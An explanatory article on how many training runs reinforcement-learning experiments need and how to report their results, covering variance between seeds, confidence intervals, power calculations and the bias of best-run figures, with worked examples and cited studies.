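# Reporting reinforcement-learning benchmark results: numbers of runs, best-run figures and claims to beat earlier work

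## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark result is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers compare its methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks such as Atari video games, simulated robots or Tetris. Papers usually report a benchmark result as a single number in a table. That number depends a good deal on chance, so its reliability depends on how many times the researchers repeated the experiment and which outcomes they included.

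In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. The program that plays is called the agent. At each step it receives the screen image, picks an action and gets a reward if a brick breaks. One game from start to end is an episode, and the total reward in it, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T for a game of T steps, is the return or score. Many algorithms discount later rewards, giving them less weight, while they learn. If the task itself has no discount, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the discount as part of the algorithm and would still report the unweighted total.

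A policy is a fixed rule for choosing actions, such as moving left when a certain screen appears. In deep reinforcement learning, the weights of a neural network determine the policy. The algorithm is the training procedure that produces the policy. It starts with random weights, plays for perhaps millions of steps, and adjusts the weights towards actions that led to higher rewards. One complete execution of this procedure is a run, and it produces one policy. The seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. A run with a new seed normally produces a different policy.

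Patterson and colleagues compare a single trained agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. Testing one agent is not enough to describe the algorithm, just as timing one rat is not enough to describe its subspecies.

### Two layers of chance

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. The same policy scores differently from episode to episode because the game or the policy's own choices vary, and the same algorithm produces different policies from one training run to the next. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) give separate measures for variation across training runs and across repeated plays of a fixed policy.

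Scores can vary widely both between games played by one policy and between policies trained with the same algorithm. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten policies with each of three algorithms on five Atari games and had every policy play 100 games. For one algorithm and game, the ten policies had similar spreads of scores, so chance differences over a few games could have been mistaken for differences between policies. In Q\*bert, the scores of one algorithm's policies fell into two clusters. Their average, about 2,425 points, was between the clusters, in a range where the policies rarely scored.

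Testing one policy thoroughly does not measure the second layer, the variation between training runs, as an invented example shows. Suppose an algorithm's first run yields a policy that averages 420 points over 1,000 test games. Single games typically land about 100 points from that average, so the average is uncertain by about 100/√1,000, or 3.2 points, and a 95% range for this policy's average runs from 414 to 426. The researcher then trains four more times with new seeds, tests each policy over 1,000 games, and gets averages of 320, 450, 280 and 380, all outside that range. The first 1,000 games could not have shown this variation, because the same network played all of them.

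With n runs and k test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average (the square of its uncertainty) is roughly

variance of the average = (variance between runs)/n + (variance between episodes)/(n × k)

In the example, the first term is about 978 and the second is 2. Playing a million games per policy would remove the second term, but only more runs would reduce the first.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, on 30 seeds each in a small grid world, then tested every finished network three more times. Test noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the network with memory and 37% for the other, and the rest came from real differences between policies. To detect a gap of 5 percentage points between the two networks, an experimenter would need 43 seeds with one test per run, or 36 with three. But for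 a yes/no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, test noise made up 76% of the variation, and extra testing roughly halved the number of seeds needed.

*WATERFALL* (2026), which describes a system for generating reward functions automatically, treats test episodes and training runs as separate sources of uncertainty. It uses 1,000 test episodes, which keeps the standard error of a success rate to at most √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. To account for variation between training runs, it also trains ten seeds in three environments and five in a fourth. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example of that variation. Three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own run's tests, though one had the opposite sign from the other two.

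### Five scores, worked through

The five invented averages (420, 320, 450, 280 and 380) have a mean of 370. If a report gives 370 without any statement of uncertainty, that figure is a point estimate.

The standard deviation, s, measures how widely the scores of individual runs spread. The five scores differ from the mean by 50, −50, 80, −90 and 10 points. The squares of these differences add up to 19,600. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 4,900, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 70 points.

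The standard error, s/√n, describes the uncertainty of the mean. Here it is 70/√5, or about 31 points. With 20 runs of the same algorithm, the standard deviation would still be near 70, because adding runs doesn't make them more alike, but the standard error would drop to about 16.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

mean ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t depends on the number of runs and the confidence level. For five runs and 95% confidence it is 2.776, according to Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* (the row for four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs). The interval is therefore 370 ± 87, or 283 to 457. The 95% means that if the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh runs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the algorithm's true mean. The formula assumes that run scores follow a roughly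 bell-shaped distribution, which five scores are too few to check.

"370 ± 70", "370 ± 31" and "370 ± 87" can all describe the same five runs, and a reader can't interpret the number after the sign without knowing which convention the paper uses. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many medical authors choose the standard error because it makes their data look less variable. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting it at all, because it amounts to a confidence interval with a low confidence level. With five runs, one standard error either side of the mean gives a confidence level of only a little over 60%.

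The first few extra runs reduce uncertainty quickly. In the benchmark experiments of *CRAX* (2026), the half-width of the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 40% of the mean score with three runs to 22% with five. On two tasks, however, three runs happened to agree and gave a misleadingly narrow interval.

### Where the differences between runs come from

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five common sources of randomness in training:

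- The network's initial weights are random.
- During training the agent explores, which means that it sometimes takes random actions to find out what they lead to.
- The environment may be random too. Newer versions of the Atari benchmark repeat the agent's previous action, whatever it chose, with probability 0.25.
- Many algorithms store past experience and learn from random samples of it.
- The graphics processor (GPU) that does the arithmetic can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the sums differ in their last digits.

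To measure the effect of each source, they wrote a version of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Atari games, in which they controlled all five sources. They then let one source vary at a time. Each group had five runs of 20 million steps on Breakout, and each policy's score was its average over 100 test games.

| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as % of mean |
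|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Samples of past experience | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.69% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.41% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.85% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.65% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.61% |

(The environment group played the version with repeated actions, so its mean is not comparable with the others.)

The five runs in the GPU row used the same code, seeds and initial network and differed only in rounding, yet their scores had a surprisingly large standard deviation of nearly 16 points. Rounding can have this effect because a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data. A tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one action, which leads to different experience, which changes the weights further. The order of the rows is less certain than the sizes suggest, because each row has only five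 runs. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish statistically that initial weights matter more than exploration.

### What a fixed seed does and does not prove

In the first row of the table, all five runs scored 146.7. These scores are one observation repeated five times, so they are not strong evidence that deep Q-learning scores 146.7 on this version of Breakout. That observation was apparently lucky, since 146.7 is above the mean of every other group that played the same version.

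Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, tested the effect of the seed on a simulated hovering drone. Five runs with the same seed produced identical policies, with a final score of 18.43 ± 0.00 (± standard deviation). Five runs with different seeds scored 18.08 ± 1.27. A confidence interval calculated from the first set has zero width, which is absurd as a statement about the algorithm. The second set gives an interval of about 16.5 to 19.7.

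Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish replicability, which means repeating an experiment exactly and getting the same numbers, from reproducibility, which means repeating it with small differences and reaching the same qualitative result. A fixed seed helps with replicability, so someone who suspects a false positive can rerun the same experiment and look for the cause. It does not show that another seed would give a similar score, and Henderson and colleagues had already found that two groups of runs of the same code could differ significantly because of their seeds alone.

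Fixing the seed does not always make a run exactly repeatable. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their fully controlled program on two machines with different GPUs and software, the learning curves diverged. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm 100 times on a set of Atari games, repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds, and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. But when Reveron-Fonseca repeated six runs on a laptop CPU, the weights matched bit for bit. Evaluations of an algorithm should therefore count independent runs, which researchers usually get by using different seeds.

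### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Authors can mean at least three different things by a score, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The most modest claim is that *this policy scores X*. It is the right claim for someone who intends to use the policy, for instance to fly a drone. A record can also be a claim of this kind, as with the Tetris record published in 2013. One run is enough if the authors test the policy over many episodes, give a confidence interval over those episodes, and explain how they chose the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes a similar distinction. It accepts one seed for a measurement of a text-generation speed-up that barely changed across settings, with a stated error of ±2 percentage points, but rejects one seed as evidence of a training gain or of a method's stability.

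The evidence for a claim that *this algorithm scores X on average* is a set of independent runs, all included in the average, with a confidence interval computed over runs instead of episodes. In the invented example, that interval is 283 to 457, whereas a researcher who stopped after the first policy would have reported 414 to 426. Authors also have to state when they tested, over how many episodes, and which saved copy of the network they used, because X is not well defined without this evaluation protocol.

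The third claim, that *this algorithm beats that one*, is the one most researchers want to make, and it requires the most evidence. Both algorithms now contribute uncertainty. Suppose a rival also has five runs and a standard deviation of 70, with a mean of 440. Its lead is 70 points, or 19%. The standard error of the difference is √(31.3² + 31.3²), about 44, and with t = 2.306 for eight degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −32 to 172. These ten runs therefore don't establish which algorithm is better. The comparison must also use the same tasks and protocol, with comparable effort spent on tuning each algorithm.

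Even when one method reliably beats another, the scores alone do little to explain why. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the network with memory beat the smaller network without memory by 25 points and scored higher on 29 of 30 seeds. In a follow-up, when given the time step, a memoryless network of equal size came within 3.3 points of the one with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from information about how far the episode had progressed.

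Researchers often use evidence for the first claim to support the third, in three ways. First, they do few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs per task was the norm in deep reinforcement learning, because training is expensive. Second, they report a best-run figure, the highest score among several runs or among several tests during one run, as if it were typical. Third, they compare a new score obtained under one protocol with an old score obtained under another. On one Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that changing the protocol in this way changed the scores by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

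## Deciding how many training runs to do

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an algorithm commonly used for simulated robots, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged machine earns reward for running forward. They kept the settings the same and changed only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot score against training time, were so clearly apart that most readers would have judged one better than the other if they had been labelled as different algorithms.

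A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with how much the runs vary, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The main text shows one of the 126 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five. Some splits will always look significant, such as the one that puts the five highest scores in one group. The supplement describes the split as random and shows a similar one for a second algorithm, DDPG, which makes deliberate selection less likely.

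Henderson and colleagues averaged their t-test over the whole training curve instead of applying it once to the final scores. The published t of −9.09 and its p-value can't come from a single test, because a t-test on two groups of five with that t would give a p-value below 0.0001. Successive points on a curve also aren't separate evidence, since a run that is ahead at one moment is usually still ahead a little later.

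The standard error gives a rough idea of how often such gaps arise. The invented algorithm from the previous section has runs with a standard deviation of 70 points around a mean of 370, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 44 points. Two groups of five runs from this algorithm would therefore differ by more than 44 points in about one comparison in three, and by more than 87 points, or 23% of the mean, in one in twenty.

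Five runs was nevertheless typical at the time. Henderson and colleagues listed the run counts in seven well-known papers. Three papers used five runs, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two averaged only their best few runs, which also biases the results. Henderson and colleagues also cited a 2017 workshop paper by Islam and others, which found that network design could substantially change the results of both TRPO and DDPG. Extra seeds don't remove this variation, because every run in a group uses the same settings.

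Henderson and colleagues suggested power analysis, which calculates the number of runs needed from the spread of the scores and the size of the difference under study. They declined to recommend a specific number.

### The planning formula

A comparison can produce a false positive, which is a claimed difference that does not exist, or a false negative, which is a real difference that the experiment misses. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a false negative as "missing the opportunity to publish an article". More runs reduce false negatives without increasing false positives.

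The formula for the number of runs uses five quantities:

- n is the number of runs for each method, so the experiment needs 2n in total.
- d is the smallest true difference in mean score that the researcher wants to be able to detect.
- s is the standard deviation of scores between runs, which the formula assumes is the same for both methods.
- z_a depends on the false-positive rate that the researcher will accept. For 5%, counting errors in both directions, it is 1.96.
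- z_b depends on the statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For 80% power it is 0.84.

If scores have standard deviation s across runs, the mean of n runs has variance s²/n. The difference between two such means has variance 2s²/n, so its standard error is s√(2/n). To keep false positives at 5%, the researcher claims a difference only when the observed gap is more than z_a standard errors from zero.

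Now suppose the true difference is d. Observed gaps from repeated experiments will form a bell curve centred on d. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, d has to lie z_b standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the smallest difference that meets both requirements is

d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

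n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

With the usual 5% and 80%, the factor 2(z_a + z_b)² is about 15.7. A handy version is therefore n ≈ 16 × (s/d)².

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models. Here a run's score is the model's accuracy on a set of questions, and Verma puts the standard deviation between runs at about 5 percentage points. The middle column of this table gives Verma's results, and the outer columns give the results for smaller and larger standard deviations.

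| Difference to detect | Runs per method, s = 3 points | Runs per method, s = 5 points | Runs per method, s = 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 points | 16 | 44 | 86 |
| 2 points | 36 | 99 | 193 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Many published gains are about 2 points, and Verma observes that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds to support one. The number of runs needed also grows with the square of the spread, s, so a researcher who believes s is 3 points when it is really 7 will plan fewer than a fifth of the runs needed.

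The standard deviation in the formula has to come from complete, independent runs of one configuration. Verma warns against two substitutes that are often easier to get: the variation in score between saved checkpoints of one run, and the uncertainty from using a finite set of test questions. Either can be much smaller than the spread between runs, in which case the formula would give too small an n.

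### What a small number of runs can detect

Most researchers start with a budget rather than a difference they want to detect, so it is more useful for them to solve the formula for d. With five runs per method, d = 2.80 × s × √(2/5), or 1.77 standard deviations.

That answer is slightly optimistic, because the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 apply when s is known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs. Using the multipliers of the t-distribution instead (2.306 and 0.889 for two groups of five) raises the answer to 2.02 standard deviations. The correction is large with three runs and negligible with fifty.

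| Runs per method | Detectable difference, simple formula | Detectable difference, t-distribution | In the invented example (s = 70, mean 370) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29 s | 3.03 s | 212 points (57%) |
| 5 | 1.77 s | 2.02 s | 141 points (38%) |
| 10 | 1.25 s | 1.33 s | 93 points (25%) |
| 20 | 0.89 s | 0.91 s | 64 points (17%) |
| 50 | 0.56 s | 0.57 s | 40 points (11%) |

In the previous section, an invented rival led by 70 points after five runs of each method, but that was too few runs for a conclusive result. As the table shows, if the true lead is 70 points, or one standard deviation, five runs per method give only about a 29% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance requires 17 runs per method.

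Real comparisons look much the same. On Walker2d, another simulated robot, Henderson and colleagues found that the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG over five runs each. The p-value was 0.33, and the 95% interval for the relative difference ran from −81% to +112%.

Too few runs also distort the results that reach significance. With five runs per method and s near 70, an observed gap is significant only if it exceeds about 102 points (2.306 × 44). If the new method's true lead is 70 points, any significant result in its favor must overstate that lead by at least 46%. Someone who repeats the experiment will usually find a smaller gain, even if the original researchers did nothing wrong and the new method is better.

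### Choosing a test for small samples

After the runs are finished, the researcher needs a test or a confidence interval for the difference. The ordinary t-test assumes that both methods have the same spread. Since that is rarely true of two different algorithms, Colas and colleagues recommended Welch's t-test in their 2018 paper. It lets each method have its own standard deviation:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

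For the invented pair this is 70/44.3, or 1.58, well short of the 2.306 needed for significance with five runs each.

The bootstrap is a popular alternative. It draws many samples from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean of each. The middle 95% of those means gives a 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs.

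For the five invented scores (420, 320, 450, 280 and 380), the nominal 95% bootstrap interval for the mean is roughly 370 ± 55, while the 95% t-based interval is 370 ± 87. The bootstrap interval is too narrow, with an actual confidence level of about 85%, because the bootstrap treats the five scores as the whole population, and five scores rarely include the extremes.

Colas and colleagues (2018) report a real false positive. They compared two algorithms with the same true performance on HalfCheetah, using five seeds for each. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so the difference was significant by both methods.

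Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured error rates by simulating a thousand comparisons for each combination of test, sample size and type of distribution. In one set of simulations the two methods had identical average performance, so every significant result was an error, and a sound test should have produced one in about 5% of comparisons. The bootstrap produced far more unless the samples had over 40 runs. They conclude that researchers should never use the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs. They set a minimum of 10 for the permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the runs to see how large a gap chance can produce.

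The t-tests did better in small samples, but every test produced too many false positives in some cases. When one method had a symmetric distribution and the other a skewed one with twice the spread, even the tests that compare means had false-positive rates near 10%, and larger samples did not fix this. Rank-based tests, which people often recommend for non-normal data, had even higher rates in several of these cases. Welch's test is a reasonable default for a typical comparison, but a p-value of 0.04 from skewed scores is weak evidence.

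Colas and colleagues also trained two widely used algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimated that tests of the mean need 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. They found that with five runs, the gap would have to be three to four times as large.

These figures don't match the planning formula exactly. It gives 19 runs for a gap of 0.93 standard deviations, and the table above puts the limit for five runs at about twice the SAC–TD3 gap, not three or four times. Their wider simulations agree with the theory for small differences and are more pessimistic about large ones:

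| True difference | Runs per method, t-test theory | Runs per method, Colas and colleagues' simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 64 | more than 50 |
| 1 s | 17 | close to 20 |
| 2 s | 6 | a bit more than 10 |

The formula is good enough for planning, because the uncertainty in s is usually larger than these disagreements. But when it gives a number below ten, it makes sense to do ten runs anyway.

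Researchers who make several comparisons need even more runs. If they test a new method on ten tasks at the 5% level and it has no advantage on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, z_a rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the number of runs needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation rises from 16 to 27 per task.

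### When a few runs agree by luck

Three similar scores are not enough to conclude that an algorithm is stable or that more runs are unnecessary, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of spread as well as of the mean. Even when scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true standard deviation about 22% of the time. The figure is about 9% with five runs and about 1% with ten.

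*CRAX*, a paper on a fast simulator for testing safe robot control, reports results for eight algorithms trained with 20 seeds each on eight tasks, and calculates how the 95% interval would have looked with fewer seeds. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training, and their ranking was unclear. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the three-seed intervals were misleadingly narrow. The next 17 runs contradicted the first three, and a researcher could not have foreseen this from the three-seed results.

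The CRAX team say that using more than five seeds narrows the interval only a little on most tasks. This is a fair description of interval width but a poor guide for comparing methods. Going from five runs to 20 cuts the smallest detectable difference from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.9, enough to detect many of the gains that papers report. The team used ten seeds for their main results, and the interval was still about 30% of the mean on the hardest tasks, compared with about 5% on the easiest.

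Results on the hard tasks stay uncertain because the agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful. Their scores fall into two groups, like the two clusters that Clary and colleagues found in Q\*bert.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that an algorithm's average score differed greatly between three seeds and ten. Their system uses a language model to rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms and keeps the versions that score best. They tested one rewritten algorithm on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Successful runs scored about −130, and failed runs scored exactly −200. The algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded.

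If the true success rate is 80%, a three-run experiment has these possible results:

| Failed runs out of three | Probability | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −130 |
| 1 | 38% | −153 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

The true average would be −144, which no three-run experiment can produce. Li and colleagues' first draw was unlucky. The most likely outcome is three successes, which would overstate the average and, with almost no spread, make the algorithm look perfectly reliable.

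For a task like this, the number of successes is more informative than the mean. The original algorithm failed on all ten seeds, so the new algorithm's eight successes out of ten are strong evidence of an improvement (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the new algorithm's success rate runs from 44% to 97%.

The planning formula also changes, because the spread of a yes/no outcome depends only on its success rate, p:

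n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% takes 79 runs per method. An improvement from 0% to 80% is obvious after ten.

Li and colleagues switched to ten seeds for MountainCar but kept three for their other tasks, including some with the same problem. In one of these, where a robot arm moves an object from one place to another, the rewritten algorithm's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The results table reports the mean, 964.7, as a 141-fold improvement over the original algorithm's 6.8. But one good run in three, against none in three for the original, is easily compatible with no improvement. The table also gives the spread as 1,359.5, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula divides by one less than that, which matters with only three runs, and gives 1,665.

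They are more cautious about the results of starting the search from strong public versions of an algorithm. Scores rose on all nine tasks, but they point out that six of the gains were smaller than the combined spread of the two sets of runs. With three runs per method, a gain needs to be about twice that spread to have an 80% chance of being detected, and at most one of the nine was that large. Gains on all nine tasks are still some evidence that the search helps in general, but they don't show which tasks it helps on.

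### Whether enough runs are affordable

Li and colleagues' timings allow a rough check on whether this many runs is practical. A full evaluation in their experiments, with three runs of a million steps, took between 4 and 10 hours of GPU time, with an average of about 5.8. At that average, one run takes just under 2 GPU-hours, and comparing two methods with 17 runs each takes about 66.

That is feasible for one comparison but not for every idea tested. Each of their searches produced about 230 candidate algorithms, and 17 runs of each would take some 7,500 GPU-hours. So they tested candidates in stages. Every candidate got one short run, the promising ones got two longer runs, and only five finalists got three full runs. This reduced the computation from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to about 87. Doing 17 full runs each of the winner and the original algorithm would have used only a small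 part of the GPU-hours saved. The objection is therefore sound for screening, where an error does little harm, but much weaker for the comparison in the abstract.

Faster or smaller tasks also make more runs feasible. On one *CRAX* task, a 500-million-step run of PPO, a standard algorithm, takes 13 minutes on a single GPU. At that speed, forty runs, enough for two methods with 20 seeds each, would take less than nine hours. The *CRAX* team ran their full set of experiments in two weeks and estimate that an older simulator would have needed close to a year. But a result on a small task is evidence only about that task, and a method built for large problems may show no advantage on it.

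Reducing s also reduces the number of runs needed. Since n is proportional to s², a spread one third as large needs only a ninth of the runs. Verma found that training with the model's weights stored in a compressed 4-bit format cut the spread to about a third, which lowered the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. But the compressed model is a different system, so the result may not carry over to the original. Verma also had to retract an earlier claim, based on a single seed, that compression caused no loss of quality. Larger test sets and fixed test settings are safer ways to reduce s, but they affect only the part of the spread that comes from testing.

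In a paired design, the researcher matches each run of one method with a run of the other and analyses the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between matched scores, the required number of runs becomes

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² (1 − ρ) / d²

If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed, but a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only a tenth. Giving both methods the same seed doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation even between two sets of runs of the same algorithm with the same seeds. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired. Pairing is more likely to help when the matched runs share something that strongly affects the score, such as a pretrained starting network or a randomly generated maze. A pilot experiment can show whether the shared element has that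 effect.

The two methods don't need equal numbers of runs either. If 50 runs of the baseline already exist under the same protocol, five new runs of the other method are enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations by the simple formula, compared with 1.8 for five against five. Adding baseline runs beyond 50 helps very little, because the five new runs account for nearly all the uncertainty.

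For the largest models, none of this may be enough, and the remaining option is to make a weaker claim. Verma advises working out the smallest difference the budget allows researchers to detect and not reporting gains below it. With a spread of 5 points, a budget of 16 runs per method is enough to defend a 5-point gain but not a 2-point one. A researcher with the budget for only three runs can still publish all three scores, describe the result as preliminary, and leave out the word "outperforms".

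### A procedure for fixing the number

1. **Define the score of a run.** Settle the evaluation protocol first, so that each run gives exactly one number.

2. **Do a pilot.** Train the baseline five to ten times with its final settings, and the new method too if possible. Plot every score. If the scores fall into two groups, plan for success rates instead of means.

3. **Estimate the spread, then raise the estimate.** A standard deviation from five runs is very uncertain: the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. With ten runs the range is 0.7 to 1.8. A cautious plan multiplies the pilot's figure by about 1.6 after five runs or 1.3 after ten, which gives roughly 80% confidence that the true spread is no larger. This assumes bell-shaped scores.

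4. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** This is a judgement about use. It might be the gain that would persuade someone to switch methods, or one that would justify the extra computing cost. The gap seen in the pilot is a bad choice, because it is noisy, and people tend to go ahead with a full experiment when that gap happens to be large.

5. **Calculate n.** Use the planning formula, add a run or two if the answer is below about 20, and don't go below ten. Apply the Bonferroni correction if there will be several tests.

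6. **Write n down before the main experiment, and keep to it.** It is tempting to test after five runs and add more if the result is not yet significant. Someone who tests after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of about 13% instead of 5%. Replacing a run because its score was disappointing is worse. A crashed run needs a rule in advance too, since some crashes are failures of the algorithm.

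In the invented example, suppose a five-run pilot gives s = 70, and the researcher decides that a lead of less than 74 points, or 20%, would be too small to matter. The researcher then needs 15 runs per method using the pilot's figure, or 35 using the cautious figure of 109. If the researcher extends the pilot to ten runs and s is still 70, the cautious figure falls to about 91 and the plan to 24 runs per method, so five extra pilot runs reduce the plan by 11 runs per method. If 24 is too many, the researcher can do ten, but should state in advance that the experiment can reliably detect only a lead of about 25% or more.

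## Reporting the best run and reporting the average

After the planned runs, a researcher has ten or twenty scores but often has room for only one number in the results table. The mean of all the runs estimates what another run of the algorithm would score. The highest score is more impressive, and some readers have a good reason to want it, but it depends on the number of runs and how widely their scores varied, as well as on how good the algorithm is.

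### What a maximum measures

The best score from N runs tends to rise as N grows, even though the algorithm stays the same. The best score is at most v only if all N runs score at most v. If each run has probability F(v) of doing so and the runs are independent, the probability that all N do is F(v)^N, which shrinks as N grows.

For scores that follow a bell curve, the average result is

expected best of N runs = mean + c_N × s

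where s is the standard deviation between runs and c_N depends only on N. The last column of the table applies the formula to the invented algorithm from the earlier sections, with a mean of 370 points and s = 70.

| Runs, N | c_N | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 370 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 429 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 451 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 478 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 501 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 546 |

The highest of the five invented scores was 450, almost exactly what the formula predicts for an algorithm that averages 370. Readers can also use the formula to estimate the mean from the best score. If a paper gives only a best score of 500 from 20 runs, and similar experiments have a spread of about 70, the mean was probably near 370.

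Comparing best scores can make one algorithm look better than another when their averages are equal. Suppose a second algorithm also averages 370 but has a standard deviation of only 35. After five runs of each, the expected best scores are 451 for the first algorithm and 411 for the second, a lead of 10%. The first will have the higher best score in about 78% of such comparisons. Its worst score also tends to be about 40 points lower, which a best-run figure doesn't show.

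Unequal numbers of runs have a similar effect. Suppose one team runs the invented algorithm three times, and another team runs the same algorithm 20 times under a new name. Their expected best scores are 429 and 501, an apparent gain of 17%. The second team will have the higher best score 87% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores, because it did 20 of the 23 runs and each run is equally likely to score highest.

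The best score is also harder to reproduce than the mean. Across repeated five-run experiments, the invented algorithm's mean score has a standard deviation of 31 points, and its best score has a standard deviation of 47. With 20 runs per experiment, the standard deviations fall to 16 and 37 points.

The c_N formula does not apply when scores fall into separate groups. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and 30% of the runs failed. The best of three such runs would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so reporting only the best of three would almost always hide the failures.

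### Better policies and lucky tests

A run can come first because its policy is really better or because the policy had luck in its test games. Usually both contribute. Suppose the policies' true averages have standard deviation s_r, and single games played by one policy have standard deviation s_e. If each policy plays k test games, the recorded scores have variance s_r² + s_e²/k. For bell-shaped scores, the winner's lead over the mean divides, on average, in the same proportion:

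real share of the lead = s_r² / (s_r² + s_e²/k)

Suppose a researcher does 20 runs, with s_r = 70 and s_e = 100, and tests each policy over only five games. The variance from luck is 100²/5 = 2,000, compared with 4,900 from real differences. The highest recorded score will be about 525, which is 155 points above the mean. Luck accounts for 29% of that lead, or 45 points. If the researcher tests the winning policy over 1,000 new games, it should score about 480.

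The score on the new games stays above 370 because the policy really is better than most. But someone who trains the algorithm again should expect 370.

| Situation, with 20 runs | Score at selection | Same policy, new games | New training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies differ, 5 test games each | 525 | 480 | 370 |
| Policies differ, 1,000 test games each | 501 | 501 | 370 |
| Policies equally good, 5 test games each | 454 | 370 | 370 |

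The new games must not influence which policy is chosen. Averaging their scores with those from the original five would bring back some of the luck, as would retesting several leading policies and reporting the best retest score.

Luck can account for a large share of the best run's lead. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment, the seed that scored best in a single test would lose roughly 16% of its lead in a retest for the network with memory and 37% for the network without memory.

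### Forms of best-run reporting

A paper that reports its best results can simply give the score of its highest run, or it can average the top few. Henderson and colleagues wrote that selecting the top runs was "not uncommon" and cited the 2016 paper on the A3C algorithm and the 2017 paper on ACKTR as examples.

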